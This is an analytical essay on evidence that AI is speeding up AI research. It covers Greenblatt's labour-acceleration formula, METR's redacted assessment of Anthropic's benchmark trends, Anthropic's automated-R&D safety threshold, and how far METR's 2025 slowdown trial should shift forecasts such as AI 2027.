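Here *P* is the pace of AI progress as a multiple of the pace without AI's help, *L* is the labour acceleration, and *C* is the factor by which computing power for experiments increases. If AI changes only the labour, *C* is 1. A fourfold labour acceleration then makes algorithmic research about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace of overall progress takes a labour acceleration of about 5.3, compared with 3.5 for algorithmic research alone.

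The formula gives the pace at one moment and leaves out diminishing returns. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a faster pace is hard to maintain because researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner. Suppose each year of progress at the old pace makes discoveries twice as hard, and the company has kept up by doubling its staff and experiments every year. AI then doubles the research input, so progress runs at twice the old pace. A year later, the company has made two years' worth of progress and discoveries are four times as hard, but ordinary growth has only doubled the input. To keep progress at twice the old pace, AI now has to multiply the input by four instead of two.

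### What it would take to double progress

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take "uplift roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", a much higher requirement than Greenblatt's. Its staff had reported an uplift of about 4×, so the estimate, read literally, means a doubling would take about 40×.

Greenblatt was very sceptical. By his formula, a labour acceleration of 40 would make progress more than five times as fast. He is unsure of the exponents, and thinks that an exponent for labour as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7 is somewhat plausible. The overall pace of progress would then be:

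| Labour acceleration | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 5.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 9.2 |

Even with an exponent of 0.3, a labour acceleration of about 21 would double progress. Anthropic's figure of 40 would require an exponent of about 0.25, just below Greenblatt's range, but Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold. If experiments were a strict bottleneck, extra labour would eventually add almost nothing, and Anthropic could be right. Greenblatt thinks a strict bottleneck is less likely, and notes that even in the AI Futures Project's model, a labour acceleration of only about 8 seems to be enough.

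The two sides may also have meant different things by uplift. Greenblatt defines labour acceleration as the value of *L* at which a company would be indifferent between keeping AI and having every employee work *L* times as fast without it, including in meetings and while thinking. Having *L* times as many employees would be worth much less, because they would have to coordinate and some work has to happen in sequence. The 4× from Anthropic's survey may not correspond to either a speed multiplier or a headcount multiplier. Greenblatt grants that if the survey mostly captures general impressions, its figure could conceivably reach 40× at about the time progress doubles.

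Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that Mythos Preview gave Anthropic a labour acceleration of about 1.55, which would make progress about 1.2 times as fast. He thought the uplift was smaller than Anthropic's survey suggested, but that a given uplift would speed up progress more than Anthropic believed. These disagreements partly cancelled out, and both concluded that progress had not doubled. Combining Anthropic's 4× with Greenblatt's formula gives 1.75 times the old pace, which is fairly close to double.

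Anthropic and Greenblatt also disagreed about what a rise in test scores would mean. Anthropic argued that even if AI had caused the recent improvement, it would have been the models that helped build Mythos Preview, not Mythos Preview itself. Greenblatt called this backwards, arguing that if weaker models had already sped up research, a stronger one should speed it up more.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

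Measuring AI progress directly avoids having to infer its pace from developers' productivity gains. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews, studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use, and saw forecasts for a future model. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

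METR accepted no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. One member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may like evidence of rapid progress, but it would also bring Anthropic closer to a threshold in its safety policy, so it isn't obvious which result would have suited the company.

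Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could state its main conclusions freely and say whether they depended on anything removed. The conclusions did depend on removed material, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers.

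Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of this. The hidden evidence wasn't conclusive either. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

### Comparing two slopes

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. It combines many benchmarks into one score for each model, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. In a standard version of that method, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

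$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(\theta_m - d_b)}}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's capability, $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a_b$ describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Models don't all have to take the same tests. If one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, their results on B put all three tests on the same scale.

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, says that Anthropic's version, AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable to Epoch AI's. To detect an acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores over time before a break and another after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one.

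METR estimated that the trend changed in October 2025 and that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The later rate is about 29 points a year (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*), which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

METR also tried other reasonable analyses, which gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, it judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR's 2025 trial took place entirely within that earlier period, so AI tools could have slowed down experienced developers in early 2025 and sped up AI research a year later.

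The index has become less reliable as models approach full marks on Anthropic's benchmarks. By the formula above, a rise from 98% to 99% on a benchmark counts for as much as a rise from 50% to 67%. A few badly written questions can therefore noticeably change the estimated capability of a strong model, unless the index includes enough harder benchmarks to correct the estimate.

Some of the apparent acceleration might also be a single jump. Suppose scores had been rising by 15 points a year, and then a much larger model added 14 points at once. Scores would rise by 29 points that year and 15 the next, whereas a steeper slope would bring another 29 the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could have argued that the only change was a jump at Mythos, but that the internal models METR included rule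 this out. Including them also raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit, but finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. In that case, 1.4 would be the better estimate. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with other companies misleading and favour 1.9.

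### What caused the acceleration

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. The 80% applies to the faster pace in October 2026, not to the whole year. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

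Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version, writes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing the faster pace to AI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence of the cause. The public can check little beyond the process of elimination, and ruling out training compute still leaves possibilities such as more computing power for experiments, a larger staff or a better training method.

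A late-2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) offers the rival explanation that Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up by a similar amount until late 2025. Coding agents in 2024 were too weak to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so a doubling evidently doesn't require much help from AI.

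Epoch AI's data support the first part of this. The best score on its index has risen about 90% faster since April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became more important. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, which weakens the argument that Anthropic could have kept up its pace for a year only with continuing help from AI.

But if Anthropic had only been catching up, adding the other developers should bring the ratio close to 1, because their earlier scores already include OpenAI's acceleration. METR got 1.4, which suggests that something else was also speeding up progress. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because Anthropic was already improving somewhat faster than OpenAI before either company accelerated. Both explanations may be partly right, which is consistent with METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025.

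The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't help to decide between these explanations. It covers the uncertainty in fitting lines to scattered scores, and the scores could follow the same lines whether AI or a new training method caused the change. METR could largely rule out other causes in its 2025 trial by randomizing the tasks. At Anthropic, METR compared the company before and after a date around which many things changed, and it had no control group with the same staff, chips and methods but no AI.

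Anthropic could randomize part of its research, for example by drawing lots each month to decide which projects get its newest internal model. That would measure the model's effect on those projects, but the result would be harder to extend to the company's overall progress, because projects without the model would still benefit from better data or training code produced by projects that had it.

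Greenblatt's formula gives a rough idea of how much faster researchers would have to be working to explain METR's figures. The table assumes that AI causes 80% of the increase in pace and that it affects only labour:

| Acceleration in scores | Part due to AI alone | Labour acceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 2.0 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 3.8 |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | 8.7 |

The figure for all developers' models implies that AI roughly doubles researchers' speed, near the lower end of Kwa's estimates. The main estimate for Anthropic implies nearly a fourfold speedup. Cotra suggests the speedup may be about tenfold. In her calculation, doubling overall progress requires algorithmic improvements to come two to three times as fast. She treats labour and experiments as equally important, so labour must speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Diminishing returns over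 the past year then raise the required speedup to perhaps 10 times.

Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain, but notes that it agrees surprisingly well with Anthropic employees' informal reports of a 12-fold uplift. The agreement is weak evidence, because self-reports have been badly wrong before and her calculation gives a much lower answer if progress is only 1.4 times as fast. Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview was 1.55, so a labour acceleration of 10 by October would mean either that AI had become far more useful within months or that his guess was far too low.

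Even if its size and cause remain in doubt, a real acceleration at Anthropic is a problem for the argument that starts from METR's 19%. If AI caused the acceleration, at least one of the five premises is false. If something else did, the fifth premise is false as written, because progress sped up without AI making researchers faster. That second case, however, wouldn't support forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development.

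### The August risk report and Anthropic's threshold

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from more computing power or other inputs.

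In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, which was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

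The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. A reader of the public version could reasonably have thought Anthropic was confident that it was below the threshold, when its best estimate was almost exactly at the threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Both can be true because the threshold is an early warning, and AI can speed up research a good deal while people still direct the work and can stop it. In its report, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to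 release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), attributes that change to recent cybersecurity incidents, not to faster research.

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interpreted METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

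The policy allows this because expecting a doubling is enough, which is reasonable for a warning. But Anthropic's announcement includes a forecast, and Anthropic's forecasts were among the evidence that METR saw and couldn't publish, so the announcement isn't a second measurement confirming METR's.

### Better scores and whole jobs

METR's assessment covers well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how closely progress on them tracks usefulness in real work. Revenue is another possible measure of usefulness, because customers pay for AI that does something they need. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so combined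 growth would have risen as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even if neither company's growth rate had changed.

Tests on ordinary work are more direct. In one such test in November 2026, all six models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its employees. This result is a useful check on the idea that a model with record scores can take over a research job, but it is weak evidence about whether progress has sped up, because a single test doesn't measure how quickly models are improving. Models that started far enough below the standard could improve twice as fast as before and still fail. Epoch AI could measure the pace of improvement on real work by giving the same tasks to each new generation of models.

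METR judged in September that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research. It now refers readers to a longer, more thorough assessment, in which an early version of the model is called "Model 3 Early". METR had much more internal information for that assessment, but still found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

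Progress can accelerate well before that point, an objection METR had already raised in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR had strong evidence that computing power and experiment time won't slow progress, or only saw no sign that they had slowed it yet.

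## How far the slowdown should move a forecast

METR's trial found a slowdown in early 2025, and its later work at Anthropic pointed to an acceleration. A forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, how far a result should move a forecast depends on how much more likely that result was under one view of the future than under another. If optimists and sceptics about automating AI research had equal reason to expect a slowdown in METR's trial, the result should not change their forecasts, however surprising it was.

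### An update with assumed numbers

Suppose that in July 2025, just before METR published its trial, a forecaster gave a 30% chance that AI would at least double the pace of AI research within two years. The forecaster also thought that a trial like METR's had a 30% chance of finding a slowdown if this acceleration was coming and a 50% chance if it wasn't. All three numbers are illustrative assumptions.

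Out of 100 possible futures, 30 then contain the acceleration, and the trial shows a slowdown in 9 of those. The other 70 don't contain it, and the trial shows a slowdown in 35 of those. The trial therefore shows a slowdown in 44 futures, and 9 of them contain the acceleration, so the forecaster should lower the probability from 30% to 9/44, or about 20%, after seeing the result.

Further evidence is easier to add using odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

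$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{acceleration})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{no acceleration})}$$

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Here the old odds are 30/70, or 0.43, and the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Multiplying them gives new odds of 0.26, which is again a probability of about 20%.

Now suppose that later evidence is five times as likely if the acceleration is coming as if it isn't. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled might be such evidence, though the factor of five is another assumption. It would raise the odds to 1.29 and the probability to about 56%. Without the slowdown, it would have raised the forecast from 30% to 68%, so the trial still lowers the forecast by 12 percentage points.

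The next table shows the probability after the slowdown, followed by the probability after the later evidence as well:

| Starting probability | Slowdown ratio 0.2 | Slowdown ratio 0.6 | Slowdown ratio 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2%, then 10% | 6%, then 25% | 9%, then 33% |
| 30% | 8%, then 30% | 20%, then 56% | 28%, then 66% |
| 60% | 23%, then 60% | 47%, then 82% | 57%, then 87% |

The strength of the later evidence matters just as much. In the main example, the final probability of acceleration is 34% if that evidence is twice as likely with acceleration as without it, and 72% if it is ten times as likely.

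Forecasters can easily count the same evidence more than once. Anthropic's benchmark trend, METR's assessment and Anthropic's statement that it had met its own threshold all draw heavily on the same internal data. A forecaster who treated these as independent and multiplied the odds by five for each would reach 97%.

The ratio of 0.6 for the slowdown can be derived from a few assumptions. Suppose that early-2025 tools cut task times by 11% on average across comparable trials if the world is heading for acceleration, and made no difference on average if it is not. Suppose too that true effects vary between trials by 0.22 on the log scale, the medical figure from the earlier reanalysis of METR's data. After adding METR's chance error of 0.080, about 30% of trials would find a slowdown in the first case and 50% in the second, which gives a ratio of about 0.6. The ratio is also about 0.6 for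 a result of exactly +19%.

If every trial measured the same effect, only the chance error would matter. The likelihood ratio would be about 0.013, and the forecast would fall from 30% to below 1%. An update that large requires treating METR's result from sixteen developers as a precise measurement of AI's usefulness everywhere. A forecaster who expects the effect to vary between trials should update modestly.

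### Which forecasts counted on early help

The trial matters most to forecasts in which AI speeds up human researchers well before it replaces them. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. By early 2026, OpenBrain's algorithmic progress is 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and by the end of that year it is about 1.9 times as fast. A new model triples the pace in January 2027.

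These multiples already allow for time spent waiting for experiments, so researchers have to speed up by more than the multiples suggest. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, they have to work about 2.1 times as fast for algorithmic research to go 1.5 times as fast, and about 3.2 times as fast for it to go 1.9 times as fast. METR measured coding at 0.84 times its normal speed less than a year before OpenBrain's researchers were supposed to be working twice as fast.

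The assumptions about 2025 were milder. In *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied the scenario, Jurkovic guessed that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. Jurkovic expected progress to be 5% to 60% faster than in 2024 once a system reached the next milestone, top scores on a set of AI research engineering tasks called RE-Bench. Lifland roughly agreed. They also assumed that limited computing power would cancel much of any productivity gain, so a 50% gain for researchers might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%.

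A slowdown contradicts even the low end of those ranges, but correcting the figure for 2025 changes the forecast little by itself. If AI makes progress 15% faster, a year's worth of progress takes about ten and a half months, so without that speedup it takes about a month and a half longer. The trial changes the forecast more if it leads a forecaster to expect the larger speedups of 2026 and 2027 to come late as well.

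The scenario was also faster than most of its creators expected. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to match humans generally, but their median dates were somewhat later. Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Evidence that progress is slower than in the scenario therefore counts less against its creators' beliefs than against the scenario itself.

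### What the forecasters changed

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, published a new model. With Lifland's median settings, the old model had put the arrival of superhuman coders in January 2027, while the new one put it in December 2031. These are AI systems that can do all of an AI company's coding much faster and more cheaply than its best engineer. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the five-year delay roughly as follows:

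| Change to the model | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Less speedup from AI before superhuman coders | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments counted as an input | 1 year |
| New estimates for other settings, mainly the trend in time horizons | 1 year |

A coding trial could have changed only the two-year item, but the explanation given for that item is about the forecasting model. The old model neglected diminishing returns, so a constant doubling of research effort produced a constant doubling of progress. It also overestimated how much the systems that come before superhuman coders would help, and a programming error caused about half of that overestimate.

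The error is easy to see in an example from Lifland and Jurkovic. Suppose AI multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by 1.1 today and will multiply it by 8.5 once superhuman coders arrive. They had meant the gain above 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway there, the multiple should be

$$1 + 0.1\sqrt{\frac{7.5}{0.1}} \approx 1.87$$

but the code applied exponential growth to the whole multiple and got 3.06. In the older model that contained it, this mistake shifted the median date by about nine months.

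The forecasters wrote that better modelling had changed their views more than new evidence had. They cited METR's trial in a footnote as evidence that people overestimate how much AI helps them, but in the main text they still thought AI was probably speeding up research to some extent. So they accepted the trial's finding about self-reports without applying the slowdown to AI researchers.

The forecasters' personal estimates changed less than the model's output. In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of superhuman coders was 2030, later than the models' estimates, because Lifland expected the models to contain unknown mistakes. By February 2026, Lifland expected full coding automation in the early 2030s.

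The trial had a clearer effect on the forecasters' view of past progress. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but AI's contribution to research was behind, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. They now thought AI was helping about as much at the end of 2025 as they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. They explained that their original estimate was too high because they had made it before METR published its trial.

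The scenario's multiple of 1.9 for the end of 2026 now looks more plausible. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic, Greenblatt's split between algorithms and computing power implies that algorithmic progress there was about 2.1 times as fast as it would have been without AI. METR's lower figure, which includes other companies' models, implies about 1.5. Both estimates depend on METR's uncertain judgement about the cause, but a forecast that assumed too much help from AI in 2025 could still be roughly right about 2026.

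### A forecast based on uplift

By mid-2026, the AI Futures Project was basing its forecasts mainly on coding uplift, the speedup that AI gives to software engineers at leading AI companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a simple version in which the gain above 1 doubles at a constant rate:

$$\text{months remaining} = D\,\log_2\frac{U_{\text{auto}} - 1}{U_{\text{now}} - 1}$$

Here *D* is the doubling time in months, $U_{\text{now}}$ is the present uplift and $U_{\text{auto}}$ is the uplift at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. With those values, the gain (the uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months.

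Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the speed factor for the new recruits in METR's second experiment, as something like a lower bound, because of that experiment's selection effects. The formula shows how much the starting figure matters:

| Present uplift | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 31 months | 44 months | 71 months |
| 1.2 | 23 months | 33 months | 53 months |
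| 2 | 15 months | 21 months | 34 months |
| 4 | 9 months | 13 months | 21 months |

Replacing Kokotajlo's speed factor of 2 with METR's 1.04 adds almost two years to the forecast. The 2025 result doesn't fit the formula, because a speed factor of 0.84 is a gain of −0.16, and doubling a negative gain makes the slowdown worse. To use this model from early 2025, a forecaster would have to start the curve later, once AI had begun to help.

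The doubling time is just as important, and the evidence for it is weak. Kokotajlo started with surveys in which Anthropic employees' reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain above 1 rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and then to 5 months out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

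Employees probably overstate their uplift, but Kokotajlo argued that this wouldn't change the doubling time unless the bias was growing. He is right if they always exaggerate the gain above 1 by the same proportion. If they instead overestimate their total speed by a constant factor, the doubling time does change. Dividing the reported speedups of 1.25 and 4 by 1.2 gives 1.04 and 3.3, so the gain grows 56-fold instead of 12-fold. Dividing by 1.49, the factor by which METR's developers overestimated their speed in 2025, reduces the first figure to 0.84, which leaves no gain to double.

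In December 2025, Kokotajlo wished for a high-quality uplift study every six months, which would provide a trend to extrapolate. A single trial can't provide one, even if its result is exactly right. The trend would be very different if a speed factor of 0.84 were followed a year later by 1.2 rather than 0.85.

### Forecasts that don't depend on early help

Some forecasts start from computing power. In 2020, Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, allowed for better algorithms, and got a median date of 2050 for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. A coding trial has no obvious place in that calculation, and extrapolating AI companies' revenue doesn't need one either. If revenue of about $20 billion a year kept growing 4.1-fold annually, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end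 of 2031. An obvious weakness of this extrapolation is that fast-growing industries have always slowed down eventually.

Other forecasts combine computing power with gradual automation. The economic researcher Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE both estimate the computing power needed to automate 20% of research tasks and then all of them. The trial is partly relevant to these models because, in both, AI speeds up research before it automates all of it. Davidson's original settings gave 2040 for AI that can do nearly everything humans can, and GATE's median settings give 2034. Updating Davidson's model for faster growth in computing power and algorithms brings its date forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s, a much larger change than one coding trial could justify.

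The trial also provides little evidence about what happens after AI takes over coding completely. In *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that superhuman coders would speed up algorithmic progress about fivefold. They reasoned that a company with nearly instant coding could use all its chips on its most urgent project, catch bugs before they ruined an experiment, and replace some large experiments with smaller ones. They guessed a range for each benefit, such as 1.5 to 3 for concentrating the chips, and combined the ranges to get about 5.8, which they rounded down to 5 after other adjustments.

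There are good reasons to doubt that estimate. Kokotajlo and Lifland got a speedup of 417 from a similar breakdown for superhuman researchers, considered it too high, and chose 25 based on other methods. But the time METR's developers lost correcting a 2025 assistant isn't evidence about those benefits.

The trial should also do little to change some sceptics' forecasts. People who think that computing power for experiments limits AI progress would expect little acceleration even if assistants had doubled programmers' speed. Their view is consistent with either a slowdown or a speedup, so the trial can support them only to the extent that their scepticism depends on AI being poor at helping with code.

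### The case for a large update

One argument for a large update is that benchmarks overstate usefulness, a point Becker and colleagues made in 2025. If models that did well on coding tests slowed down skilled developers, a forecast that extrapolates from benchmark scores may predict useful systems years too early.

*AI 2027* was open to this objection because its coding forecasts extrapolated METR's time horizons. But Lifland had partly allowed for it. He estimated that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of about six months on real work, but about ten years on an extended version of METR's tests. A forecaster who treated the two horizons as equal would need to make a larger correction.

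The other argument is that people inside AI companies may misjudge their gains, as the developers in METR's trial did. In 2026, Todd cited the trial as a reason to doubt the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. Todd preferred Greenblatt's much lower estimate, but still thought that existing trends alone would probably lead to an intelligence explosion within three or four years.

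Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Anthropic's survey as an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses. Employees chose from fixed options, and an example of a 1.25-fold uplift in the survey may have influenced their answers. These flaws justify caution about the survey regardless of METR's trial.

Few forecasters seem to have made a large update based on the slowdown alone. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the *AI 2027* timelines, reviewed the scenario six months after it appeared. According to Longterm Wiki's *AI 2027, 6 Months Later*, FutureSearch thought the case for a rapid takeoff by 2027 had weakened because only Anthropic was strongly focused on coding agents for its own research, while other companies were prioritising consumer products. This reason concerns what companies were trying to do, so it would have applied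 even if the tools had worked well.

Greenblatt also doubted the fastest forecasts. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance. But in 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%, partly because AI had become able to complete very large software tasks when the results were easy to check.

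### The case for a small update

The slowdown should move a forecast only a little, mainly because it may not hold for other developers or near-future tools, as Becker and colleagues warned in 2025. Simon Willison argued that year that the developers had needed longer to learn the tools. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier.

Helping someone with a task and taking it over can also have very different effects on speed. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With an unreliable agent, the developer spends 70 minutes writing instructions, checking code and fixing mistakes, so the speed factor is 0.86. With a reliable agent, the developer spends five minutes describing the task and accepts the result, so the factor is 12. Most of the 70 minutes went on supervision, which a reliable agent makes unnecessary. So a slowdown with an unreliable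 agent isn't a sign that a reliable one is far away.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also argued that AI could speed up research in ways other than speeding up existing tasks. If AI became much better than people at choosing experiments, progress could more than double even while researchers still spent half their time coding at the old speed. A trial with a fixed list of tasks can't detect this kind of improvement.

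Forecasts with early dates need AI to be useful before it is fully reliable, which weakens the case for a small update. *AI 2027* depended on algorithmic progress being 1.5 times as fast with AI by early 2026, which left less than a year for the tools to improve. The slowdown should have lowered confidence in that claim considerably. For the broader claim that AI would double the pace of research by mid-2027, a likelihood ratio between 0.6 and 0.9 seems reasonable, which would have lowered a 30% forecast to between 20% and 28%.

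### Later evidence

Signs that AI is improving faster should raise the forecast only if AI-assisted research is a likely cause. In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: its own capabilities index, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, ranging from a straight line to one that would reach infinity at a finite date. To compare the curves, it fitted each one to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the next six months, then repeated this with progressively more data.

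The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across them, two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions companies hadn't been training for. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change.

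This is evidence that capabilities were improving faster, but it does little to settle whether AI was speeding up research. If AI were increasingly improving itself, progress might follow a curve that keeps getting steeper. Epoch AI couldn't rule that out, because several such curves fitted nearly as well as the two lines. But the introduction of reasoning models in 2024 explains the change without any contribution from AI researchers' coding tools. In the worked example, the likelihood ratio for this evidence should be close to 1, far below the assumed 5.

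The same caution applies to the jump in Anthropic's own index with Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures estimated that more than eight months of normal progress had taken two months, and gave roughly even odds that AI could automate all AI research before 2028. But Anthropic had said that the gains it could identify came from human research, and the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was back on the old trend. METR later attributed most of the acceleration by October to AI, and that assessment is more relevant to the forecast.

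Evidence about what engineers produce is also more relevant. In a study of the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor merged changes estimated at more than 24 hours of work, which no one could do in a day without AI. However, the models' estimates may be wrong, and engineers may have done some of the work only because AI made it easy.

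### Forecasts for the longer run

Larger panels of forecasters expect a much slower path than Kokotajlo does. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) when artificial general intelligence would arrive. It defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

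The experts' middle range ran from 2039 to 2065, not counting the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Multiplying the median expert's two answers gives only about a 40% chance by 2050. By contrast, in mid-2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks was less than two and a half years away.

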